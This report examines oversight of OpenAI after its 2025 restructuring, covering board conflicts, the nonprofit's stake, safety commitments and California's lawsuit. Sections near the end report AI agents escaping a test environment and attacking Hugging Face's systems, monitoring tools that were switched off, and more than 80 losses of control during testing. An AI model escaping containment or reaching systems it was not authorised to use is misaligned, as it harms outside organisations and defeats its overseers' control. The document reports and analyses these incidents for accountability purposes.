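It asked OpenAI for a briefing from a senior legal officer on how the audit committee identifies and prevents conflicts. It also requested every document and communication about that committee, and all of OpenAI's current and past conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers, going back to 2015. The deadline was May 22.

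The requested policies would show whether OpenAI allows a conflicted executive to propose and negotiate deals, and the audit committee's records would show what Altman disclosed and when. But the request did not cover the contracts with Helion, Reddit or Cerebras, so even complete answers might not reveal whether OpenAI had overpaid.

The committee's stated worry about "funds donated for charitable purposes" does not fit OpenAI very well. The nonprofit had already spent most of its donations. A $500 million investment in Helion would have come from the business, which had raised its money from investors. A bad deal would still have hurt the charity as a shareholder. With a 26% stake, it would bear about $26 million of a $100 million overpayment.

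The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and Comer was the only member to sign it. *OpenAI Report Card*, which came out in October, mentioned the investigation but no findings.

### The letter to the securities regulator

Four days after the House letter, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares to the public. Austin Knudsen of Montana led the group. The others came from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. None of these states supervises OpenAI's nonprofit, and the officials wrote mainly on behalf of investors.

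The attorneys general were mainly concerned about public employees' pensions. Once OpenAI's shares are trading, they will probably join the stock indexes that many funds track, and those funds will have to buy them. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported that state pension funds would then be "forced buyers". The attorneys general wanted the SEC to make sure that OpenAI's filings disclosed conflicts of interest, important relationships and executives' transactions with the company.

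They also objected that Altman owned no OpenAI shares, writing that his finances had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance, according to the letter as quoted in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Public Citizen, by contrast, had objected in 2024 to the idea of giving him equity. Both objections have some merit. With $1.7 billion in Helion and no direct stake in OpenAI, Altman would gain personally if OpenAI overpaid for Helion's power. Giving him OpenAI shares would reduce that incentive but strengthen his interest in profit.

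The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes a stronger demand from the letter, that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" if OpenAI goes public. The SEC is poorly suited to that task because it mostly checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know. A company may generally keep doing business with other companies its chief executive has invested in, as long as it makes the proper disclosures.

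The SEC declined to comment on the letter. EyesOnOpenAI later sent the agency its own request, and its members argued in Fortune that the SEC should pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed its governance risks. They worried that the agency was moving toward less disclosure, because it had proposed lighter rules for companies that go public at high valuations.

Neither letter had produced a public result by the time OpenAI disclosed that it had confidentially submitted draft listing documents to the SEC. According to Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, OpenAI's executives were considering delaying the listing until 2027 because of the state of the stock market and the company's growing losses. The SEC's staff may have been asking OpenAI about Altman's investments, but the agency normally publishes such correspondence only after finishing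 its review.

OpenAI will have to make its listing documents public before it sells shares. Under the SEC's existing rules, these documents must cover roughly the previous three years and describe any transaction worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative has a material interest. A 2027 filing would cover transactions since January 2024, the year of the Helion and Reddit agreements. If OpenAI waited until 2028, it could leave out any 2024 deal under which it was no longer making payments.

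## What the attorneys general secured, compared with what the groups asked for

Bonta and Jennings had power over OpenAI's nonprofit, unlike the ten attorneys general who wrote to the SEC, and had already used it in October 2025. OpenAI gave notice of the restructuring on October 10 and 13, then signed a memorandum with Bonta's office dated October 27. Jennings issued her statement of no objection on October 28, the day the deal closed.

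The two agreements are nearly identical. Not For Private Gain (2026) listed OpenAI's commitments in each, and only two were in the California memorandum alone. In those two, OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in California and acknowledged that the nonprofit holds charitable assets there. The other commitments mostly concern who controls the PBC, how it makes safety decisions and what it must tell the two states.

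### Control of the company's board

The nonprofit's Class N shares give its board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The nonprofit's board can also remove them, but Not for Private Gain found that the PBC's shareholders can too, by a two-thirds vote, up to a limit of one third of the directors in any 12 months.

Shareholders would struggle to do this without the nonprofit's support. At closing, OpenAI said Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held another 47%. About nine tenths of that combined 74% would have to vote for removal, and Microsoft would have to agree. The nonprofit will lose some of this protection if it sells shares or new investors dilute its stake.

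The overlap between the two boards is a bigger problem. At closing, every nonprofit director except Zico Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so directors unhappy with the company's leadership would mostly have had to remove themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it met that requirement in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

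Todor Markov, a former employee, told Obsolete that the directors' legal duty to the mission reduces the problem, because an attorney general can enforce it. But an attorney general would first have to find out that directors had neglected the duty. OpenAI also promised yearly training for directors who serve on both boards. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

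OpenAI committed to a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, but the board itself decides who is independent. According to Obsolete, four of the eight directors at closing might not qualify. Altman was an employee, and *The OpenAI Files* had documented the business interests of the other three, Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi. If none of the four was independent, the board lacked the promised majority. The watchdogs' research on conflicts therefore seems to have had little effect on this part of the deal.

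### Safety decisions

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, so they cannot weigh lost revenue against danger as directors of an ordinary PBC could.

Profit could play no part in safety decisions, but directors could balance it against the mission in ordinary product decisions. Under the California memorandum, safety decisions include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but the memorandum does not otherwise define the term. Shortly before the deal closed, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would generate erotica. Steven Adler, who had led a product safety team at the company, argued publicly that it could not be trusted to do this safely. Directors could consider profit in deciding on the launch only if it did not count as a safety decision. Not for Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying.

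The committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter, the committee's chair, can attend all the PBC's board meetings and must receive the information the PBC's directors get. The PBC must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

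The committee already had most of these powers. OpenAI stated in the memorandum that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. The wider scope of its authority depends on a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board, which OpenAI has not published. The attorneys general kept the committee inside the charity and made OpenAI promise to notify Bonta before materially changing the committee's authority. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had no say over model releases.

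The nonprofit still has less power than it had over the capped-profit company, when its board could overrule any decision. In 2023, Altman told senators that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover them. Not for Private Gain says both arrangements have ended.

In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". He thought its value would depend on who sat on it and how close they were to OpenAI. At closing, Kolter was the only member who did not also sit on the company's board.

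### Reports, notice and enforcement

The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware law does not require PBCs to do this, but the memorandum does not specify what the report must contain. Senior managers must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's mission and strategy committee must be available to do so twice a year.

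The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material reduction in its Class N rights or a move out of California. The California petitioners had accused OpenAI of failing to give a similar 20-day notice in 2019, although it was unclear whether the law requiring that notice covered a Delaware charity. The memorandum requires notice of the transactions it lists whether or not that law applies. It gives Bonta no veto over them, but he would have time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and to go to court.

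The memorandum sets no fines. California Attorney General Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing important. He stated that he was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told him, including its assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit. The memorandum is therefore not evidence that the price was fair, though Bonta would have good grounds to reopen the matter if that assurance proved false.

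### What the 26% stake was worth

Neither the memorandum nor the Delaware Department of Justice's summary of its conditions gives a figure for the nonprofit's stake. OpenAI announced the 26% itself and valued it at about $130 billion, which implies a price of $500 billion for the whole company:

26% × $500 billion = $130 billion

The 26% stake was worth a third more than the $97.4 billion that Musk's group had offered in February 2025, which the petitioners had treated as a minimum. But this comparison makes the deal look better than it was, because OpenAI's valuation had risen quickly since the bid. Investors valued the company at $300 billion a few weeks after the bid, when a 26% stake would have been worth $78 billion. The stake became worth more than the bid only when the company's value passed about $375 billion.

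Musk was also bidding for control, much of which the nonprofit has kept. If his offer had grown in line with OpenAI's valuation, it would have reached about $162 billion by October. The nonprofit did better than that if the control it kept was worth more than $32 billion. At Weissman's 20% control premium, full control would have been worth $100 billion.

The stake is harder to compare with what the nonprofit gave up, which was the right to all profits above the investors' caps. Suppose again that investors and employees could have taken out $1 trillion under the caps, and that OpenAI will produce either $500 billion or $5 trillion in total. The nonprofit gains $130 billion from the exchange at $500 billion and loses $2.7 trillion at $5 trillion. The exchange would be a bad one for the nonprofit if the chance of the $5 trillion outcome was more than about 4.6%. These figures are invented,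 because OpenAI has not published the caps, but they show why a small chance of enormous success greatly affects the value of the right the nonprofit gave up.

The nonprofit's warrant, its right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold, makes up some of the difference. According to Obsolete, The Information reported that the warrant could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a $5 trillion valuation. If it were worth $300 billion in the example above, the break-even chance would rise only to about 5.1%. Not for Private Gain warned that the warrant could also lead the nonprofit to favor speed over caution when it decides on model releases.

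Public Citizen wanted the payment to cover at least the difference between OpenAI's value with and without the caps. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, so $130 billion met that test only if the company would have been worth at least $370 billion with the caps. Its valuation had risen by $414 billion in less than two years, from $86 billion. If removing the caps accounted for more than about 31% of that rise, the nonprofit received less than Public Citizen's minimum.

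Some critics thought the shortfall was enormous. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in the company and ended up with about a quarter. He could be right if investors were likely to reach their caps, but nobody can check this without knowing the caps and OpenAI's own profit forecasts.

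Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. The public has seen no such confirmation, but Jennings's office had hired Moelis to analyze the transaction, and OpenAI said that independent financial advisers had advised the nonprofit's board. Moelis may have reached a view on the price, although Jennings's office did not report one. The board's advisers are less reassuring, because the nonprofit's board had almost the same members as the company's.

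### Demands and results

No single settlement could have satisfied all the groups. The California petitioners wanted the charitable assets moved to independent nonprofits, while Not for Private Gain wanted the existing nonprofit to keep control. The table compares the main demands with the outcome.

| Demand | Who made it | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the restructuring | California petitioners, Public Citizen, Not for Private Gain | Not met. OpenAI had dropped its first plan in May, and neither official objected to the revised one. |
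| Independent valuation | California petitioners | Unclear. Delaware hired Moelis, but neither state published a valuation. |
| Independent charity | California petitioners, Public Citizen | Not met. The existing nonprofit received the shares. |
| Keep the profit caps | The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project | Not met. The nonprofit received 26% and a warrant instead. |
| Put the mission first | The Midas Project, the Tech Oversight Project, Not for Private Gain | Met for safety and security only. |
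| Keep the nonprofit in control | The Midas Project, the Tech Oversight Project, Not for Private Gain | Partly met. The nonprofit appoints the directors and can stop model releases but no longer manages the business. |

The attorneys general gave the groups more of what they wanted on control and safety than on money and independence. The coalition praised Bonta for listening, according to the San Francisco Foundation. But on the day of the announcement, Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, repeated the coalition's two main requests, for a fair, independent valuation of the assets and for independent governance of them.

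The lack of independence is the clearest difference from the health-care conversions, which created foundations with their own boards. A foundation can control a company and still have an independent board. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) compared OpenAI's nonprofit with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a large drug business and, according to critics of OpenAI, has a fully independent board. Bonta and Jennings could have asked for a similar separation without dissolving the nonprofit or ending its control of OpenAI, but they settled for two directors who did not sit on both boards.

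OpenAI argued that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Directors who sit on both boards know the business better than outsiders would. But a charity supposed to supervise a company will sometimes need to disagree with it, and shared directors make such disagreement less likely.

### How far the groups caused the result

The coalition takes a good deal of credit for the outcome. In May 2026, the Economic Security Project, one of its members, called EyesOnOpenAI "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate, and said the investigation had led OpenAI to abandon its original plan. Aguilar and Bracy put it even more bluntly in the title of their July article.

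Bonta's office sent OpenAI detailed questions on December 6, 2024, nearly eight weeks before the coalition's first letter, so the dates do not support the idea that the coalition started California's investigation. Bonta's rough estimate of a year and a half of work would put the start even earlier. CalMatters wrote in October 2025 that the coalition had been making its case for more than a year, so some members may have lobbied privately before the first letter. Public Citizen has a better claim to have prompted Bonta, because it wrote to him in January 2024.

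Neither official credited the groups. In the California Department of Justice's announcement, Bonta attributed the concessions to his office's investigation and "extensive negotiations with OpenAI". Jennings attributed the change of plan in May 2025 to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Bonta. Her review began before the groups' known letters to her, so Delaware would probably have examined the deal without those letters. But both officials had an interest in presenting the result as their own work.

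The best evidence of the groups' influence comes from OpenAI. When it explained its decision in May, it mentioned "hearing from civic leaders" before it mentioned its talks with the attorneys general. It did not name the leaders, who could have been members of the coalition or the advisers to OpenAI's own commission on its charitable work. By October, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) credited only the discussions with the attorneys general for the changes OpenAI had made.

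OpenAI also had its own reasons to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025, two months before the petition, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off Musk's bid. The attorneys general negotiated amid other pressures, including Musk's lawsuit, investors' deadlines and what Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) described as "a heavy lobbying campaign". Altman wrote that he had spoken to Bonta roughly two weeks before the deal closed.

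The settlement is closer to what Not for Private Gain asked for than to what the coalition wanted, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the groups influenced it. Jennings said that she had pursued nonprofit control and the primacy of the mission since her review began, and an official applying charity law might well have made the same demands without the groups' help. The groups probably made the December plan harder for Bonta and Jennings to accept by giving them legal arguments and public support for opposing it. There is no public evidence that any group's letter changed a particular term.

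A few internal records could settle the question. The document that opened Bonta's investigation would show when the investigation began and whether a complaint prompted it. Successive drafts of the agreements would show which terms the officials added after receiving letters or meeting the groups. The minutes of OpenAI's board from April and early May 2025 might show whether the directors changed the plan because they feared a lawsuit from the states, public opposition or a takeover by Musk. Bonta's files are unlikely to become public soon. According to Aguilar and Bracy, his office answered the coalition's public records request by saying that its investigation of OpenAI was still open. Agencies can usually withhold the records of an open investigation.

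## How the groups have monitored OpenAI since the settlement

After October 2025 the groups no longer had a pending plan to oppose. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to reopen the deal and also checked whether OpenAI was keeping the promises it had made to him. Not For Private Gain concentrated on checking those promises, and The Midas Project turned to a new California law on AI safety.

Compliance was hard to check because many of the promises concern what directors consider and what managers tell them, and OpenAI publishes little about either.

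### What outsiders could verify

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain went through the restructuring agreements term by term. Five people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed the assessment. They gave each of 20 commitments a status:

| Status | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; OpenAI's Charter still published |
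| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; an independent majority on the PBC's board |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and board committees |
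| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the nonprofit; the annual report on the mission |

The groups recorded no definite breach, but they could confirm compliance with only five commitments, a quarter of the total. Most of the five are easy to check from outside the company, such as where OpenAI has its headquarters. The exception is the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases, which the groups could confirm only because the committee's chair had testified in Musk's lawsuit.

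The groups labeled a term "presumed compliant" when they had seen no sign of a problem. Bonta and Jennings can judge compliance with some of these terms more reliably, since they know whether OpenAI's managers have been attending meetings.

### The overlap between the boards

The other main assessment is *OpenAI Report Card*, a website from October 2026 that sets out to grade OpenAI on its duties under the law and the California memorandum. EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly published it. The site quotes a letter that "we" sent to Bonta in May, and the quotation closely matches the Economic Security Project's summary of the coalition's letter that month.

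The coalition judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control and board governance "but not the intent". OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist. The coalition called the appointment a last-minute step that looked like public relations amid an uproar over safety.

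The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline, so "last minute" is an exaggeration. The uproar may well have influenced the timing, but OpenAI had to appoint somebody that autumn anyway. If OpenAI had only wanted to satisfy the memorandum, it could have chosen a director less likely to object to its safety decisions.

The coalition was right that the appointment changed little in votes of the full board, where directors who also serve the company outnumber Christiano and Zico Kolter nine to two. Christiano could have more influence on the Safety and Security Committee, because Kolter was its only member without a seat on the company's board when the restructuring closed.

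In July, OpenAI had also added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. They therefore have the same kind of conflict as Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, whose companies also use OpenAI's models.

In its May letter, the coalition made a more serious allegation about the board's independence. It cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, and said they raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's directors. Consulting an investor about candidates is different from letting it choose them, and the directors may have acted independently once appointed. Still, the messages are a reason for Bonta to ask how OpenAI filled those seats.

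### The safety committee's staff and its record

The committee consists of part-time directors. A contract that OpenAI has not published requires the PBC to give the nonprofit, at no cost, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit works full-time overseeing the company.

The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and had no chief executive when the assessment came out. It had hired well-qualified people to give money away, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for work on making society more resilient to AI and Jacob Trefethen for health and science.

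The PBC may have lent the committee staff without announcing it, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that the committee lacks help. But if it did, those employees would be helping to supervise their own employer. The committee would be in a stronger position with a few specialists whom only the nonprofit could hire or fire.

In his testimony in Musk's lawsuit, Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see oversight as the nonprofit's job. But the question was about research, so Taylor may not have been trying to describe everything the nonprofit does.

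EyesOnOpenAI also doubted that the committee had enough resources, but it relied partly on a warning that Not For Private Gain had issued in November 2025, so the two groups' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be. The coalition also wrote that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, but the duty to provide resources falls on the PBC.

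The best evidence that the committee does its job comes from Kolter, who told the court in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had also asked for more information before its final review many other times, and some of those requests caused delays too. He said nobody had pushed back.

He testified under oath and described specific actions, so his testimony deserves more weight than the promises in OpenAI's announcements. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee has existed since May 2024, so the requests may have come before the settlement, in which case they are weak evidence of whether the new terms work. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

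### Why the Hugging Face attack tests the committee

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

Delaying a release would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were running inside OpenAI before any release. But under the restructuring agreements, the committee oversees safety and security processes for developing models as well as deploying them. The attack is therefore a test of its oversight of development, the part of its job for which there is the least public evidence.

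Not For Private Gain collected several signs that OpenAI could have acted earlier:

- On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- OpenAI has acknowledged that the tools it uses to monitor models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

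These facts are strong evidence of poor safety practice but much weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the rule requiring the PBC's directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. Employees may have made all these choices without telling a director, and they may have simply misjudged the danger. To show a breach, an investigator would need evidence that directors knew about the problem and let the tests continue for commercial reasons. Given what outsiders know, "potentially noncompliant" is a fair description.

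The attack also does not prove that OpenAI's corporate structure was to blame, because models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems too. Not For Private Gain, however, judged OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

The most important unknown about the committee is whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. If managers did not, the committee had the same problem as the board that learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, but if they did, the public needs to know how the committee responded. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident, so the committee may have to review its own conduct.

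#### Safety rules and safety teams

OpenAI last revised its Preparedness Framework, its main internal rulebook for dangerous models, in April 2025. It had intended to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, its highest risk level, before any model reached that level. It then rated the cyber capabilities of a new model, Astra, "critical" without having updated the framework.

OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing as the model approached the threshold, and in August it promised new safeguards and a revised framework. Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI credit for this but argued that if the company updates the framework in response to a serious incident, rather than before one, the framework is probably not serving its purpose. The framework still did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment, which OpenAI had confirmed to the attorneys general ten months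 earlier.

In its second verdict, the coalition says OpenAI "removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since". Both claims need correction. OpenAI shortened the mission description in its tax return, but the legal purpose clause had not changed since 2020. One of the four teams that the coalition says OpenAI dissolved, Superalignment, was closed in May 2024, well before OpenAI restructured or shortened the description.

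A better example is the Preparedness team, which the coalition says OpenAI dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The work may have continued if OpenAI moved the staff elsewhere, but the timing is a good reason to ask who took over the team's responsibilities.

### The first report on OpenAI's mission

The PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission was most naturally due in late October 2026, a year after the restructuring closed. OpenAI does not seem to have published it by early December. It could argue that "annually" refers to a calendar year, but the report would then still be due by the end of December.

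Because the memorandum barely specifies what the report must contain, Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics. Several cover questions the groups have been unable to answer from public records, including what counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the committee has used its powers, and how much money and staff it has. Not For Private Gain asked for specific numbers on funding and staffing so that outsiders could see whether they grow or shrink.

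It also asked about OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 Charter, to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI has said little about how it would keep this promise. The PBC adopted the Charter as part of the settlement, so the attorneys general have some basis for asking.

In June 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, an organisation that helps American workers adapt to AI. Many of the other technology companies involved, including Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, appeared to be paying from their businesses. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the charity was covering a company expense. That would resemble The Midas Project's complaint to the IRS about grants in the form of credits.

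The sums could be far larger in the second case. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5% stake, but hasn't said where its own shares would come from. If they came from the nonprofit, its stake would fall from 26% to 21%, a loss of almost a fifth. If OpenAI issued new shares instead, every owner's stake would shrink, and the nonprofit's would fall to about 24.7%.

### The Midas Project's complaints about SB 53

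California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law was useful to a group that tracks broken promises because it made some of those promises legally enforceable.

The Midas Project made its first accusation within six weeks of the settlement. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). Altman had described the model as OpenAI's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity.

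The second accusation, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. Under the framework, OpenAI would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would then put the model in one of three tiers for each risk, with different precautions for each tier.

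Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its three major releases since then (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra). The Midas Project counted at least three violations. Johnston argued that companies are free to choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

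OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched the law's requirements.

That reply doesn't explain the missing tiers. According to The Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so OpenAI could not have covered that risk by using it. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would be a less serious failure than never making the assessment. The allegation is still one of the groups' best documented since the settlement, because anyone can compare the framework with the published reports on the models.

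The likely penalty is small, at most $3 million for three violations. The Midas Project cannot collect it or force OpenAI to publish the assessments. Not For Private Gain also worried that OpenAI might come to treat the stricter promises in its older framework as optional, because the law exposes the company to penalties for breaking the narrower Frontier Governance Framework.

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. According to EyesOnOpenAI, the company wanted independent audits and shutdown controls. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by making it harder for others to compete. OpenAI could want both stronger safeguards and an advantage over competitors, and it could start commissioning audits without a new law.

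### The coalition's complaints to Bonta and the SEC

In its letters to Bonta, EyesOnOpenAI tried to reopen the settlement. On May 6, 2026, while Musk's lawsuit was at trial, the coalition asked him to revisit the deal because of the evidence emerging in court. Aguilar said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval. The coalition was right to press this point, because Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. But the public evidence of conflicts and private messages does not show what OpenAI told his office, so only Bonta and OpenAI can compare that evidence with what he was told.

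Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that later in May the coalition sent a narrower complaint about OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and Sutskever had all invested in Cerebras. The coalition called the contract self-dealing and argued that OpenAI should have followed the approval procedure in section 5233 of the California Corporations Code. It asked Bonta to investigate the contract and compel OpenAI to produce documents.

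The facts justify asking who approved the contract, but the legal argument has gaps. Section 5233 covers transactions between a charity and its own directors, but the customer here was presumably the PBC, Brockman was an executive rather than a director, and Sutskever had left OpenAI in 2024. The section is also in the part of the code written for California's own charitable corporations, which was also a problem for the petitioners' 2025 argument about notice. OpenAI's own conflict-of-interest policy, which the coalition also cited, may be the better standard.

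Cerebras had revealed the investments in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's planned listing could lead to similar disclosures, which helps explain why the coalition also wrote to the SEC.

Aguilar and Bracy argued that buyers of OpenAI's shares needed to understand that a charity controls the company and must put its mission ahead of the share price. They noted that the company's articles do not define the "safety and security decisions" the nonprofit has authority over, so investors cannot tell how often it might overrule commercial plans. They also warned that if the nonprofit had received too little in 2025, a court or regulator might order OpenAI to transfer more shares to it. At a valuation of $1 trillion, each additional percentage point would cost the other shareholders $10 billion.

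This approach suits the SEC's powers better than a complaint about charitable purposes would, because the agency can require a company to disclose a risk without taking a position on who is right. But the coalition's two arguments are somewhat at odds. It told the SEC that the nonprofit almost completely controls who sits on the company's board, and told Bonta that the nonprofit lacks independent oversight. Both can be true if the nonprofit's directors have strong powers but rarely use them. Investors might find that arrangement reassuring, at least until new directors or a court changed it.

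Not For Private Gain instead asked OpenAI to confirm, before any sale of shares, that the nonprofit's power to appoint directors and the committee's contractual rights would remain in place after the listing. Confirming the appointment power matters because OpenAI might rearrange its share classes before going public, although the nonprofit would have to approve any change that harmed its special shares.

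### California's lawsuit

By the time Bonta went to court, regulators were paying more attention to OpenAI's conduct than to its corporate form. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that 42 state attorneys general were jointly investigating OpenAI over matters such as user data and the treatment of minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

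Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted communications.

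The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the PBC, but the two laws on its first page have nothing specifically to do with charities:

- **Unfair competition.** Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The allegation that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards fits here.
- **Public nuisance.** Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a nuisance that threatens the community, a category that traditionally includes things like pollution. Bonta's theory is that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

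Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he is challenging (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

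Bonta probably has an easier case under these laws than he would under the memorandum. A judge can decide whether OpenAI's testing was dangerous or its statements misleading without finding out what its directors were thinking. To enforce the memorandum's rule on safety decisions, Bonta would have to prove that the directors had considered something other than the mission.

The two kinds of case could still overlap. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he found evidence that directors shared those priorities when they made safety decisions, he could use it to argue that OpenAI had also broken the memorandum. The suit may also give him access to the committee's minutes and the warnings it received, which Not For Private Gain has been asking OpenAI to describe.

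The complaint gives little indication of what the nonprofit itself did wrong. Bonta defines "OpenAI" as both organisations and makes his main allegations against them jointly. Including the nonprofit makes sense if he wants a court order to cover the body that can halt model releases. But any penalty the nonprofit paid would come from charitable assets that Bonta is responsible for protecting. Even if only the PBC paid, the nonprofit would bear about a quarter of the cost as a shareholder.
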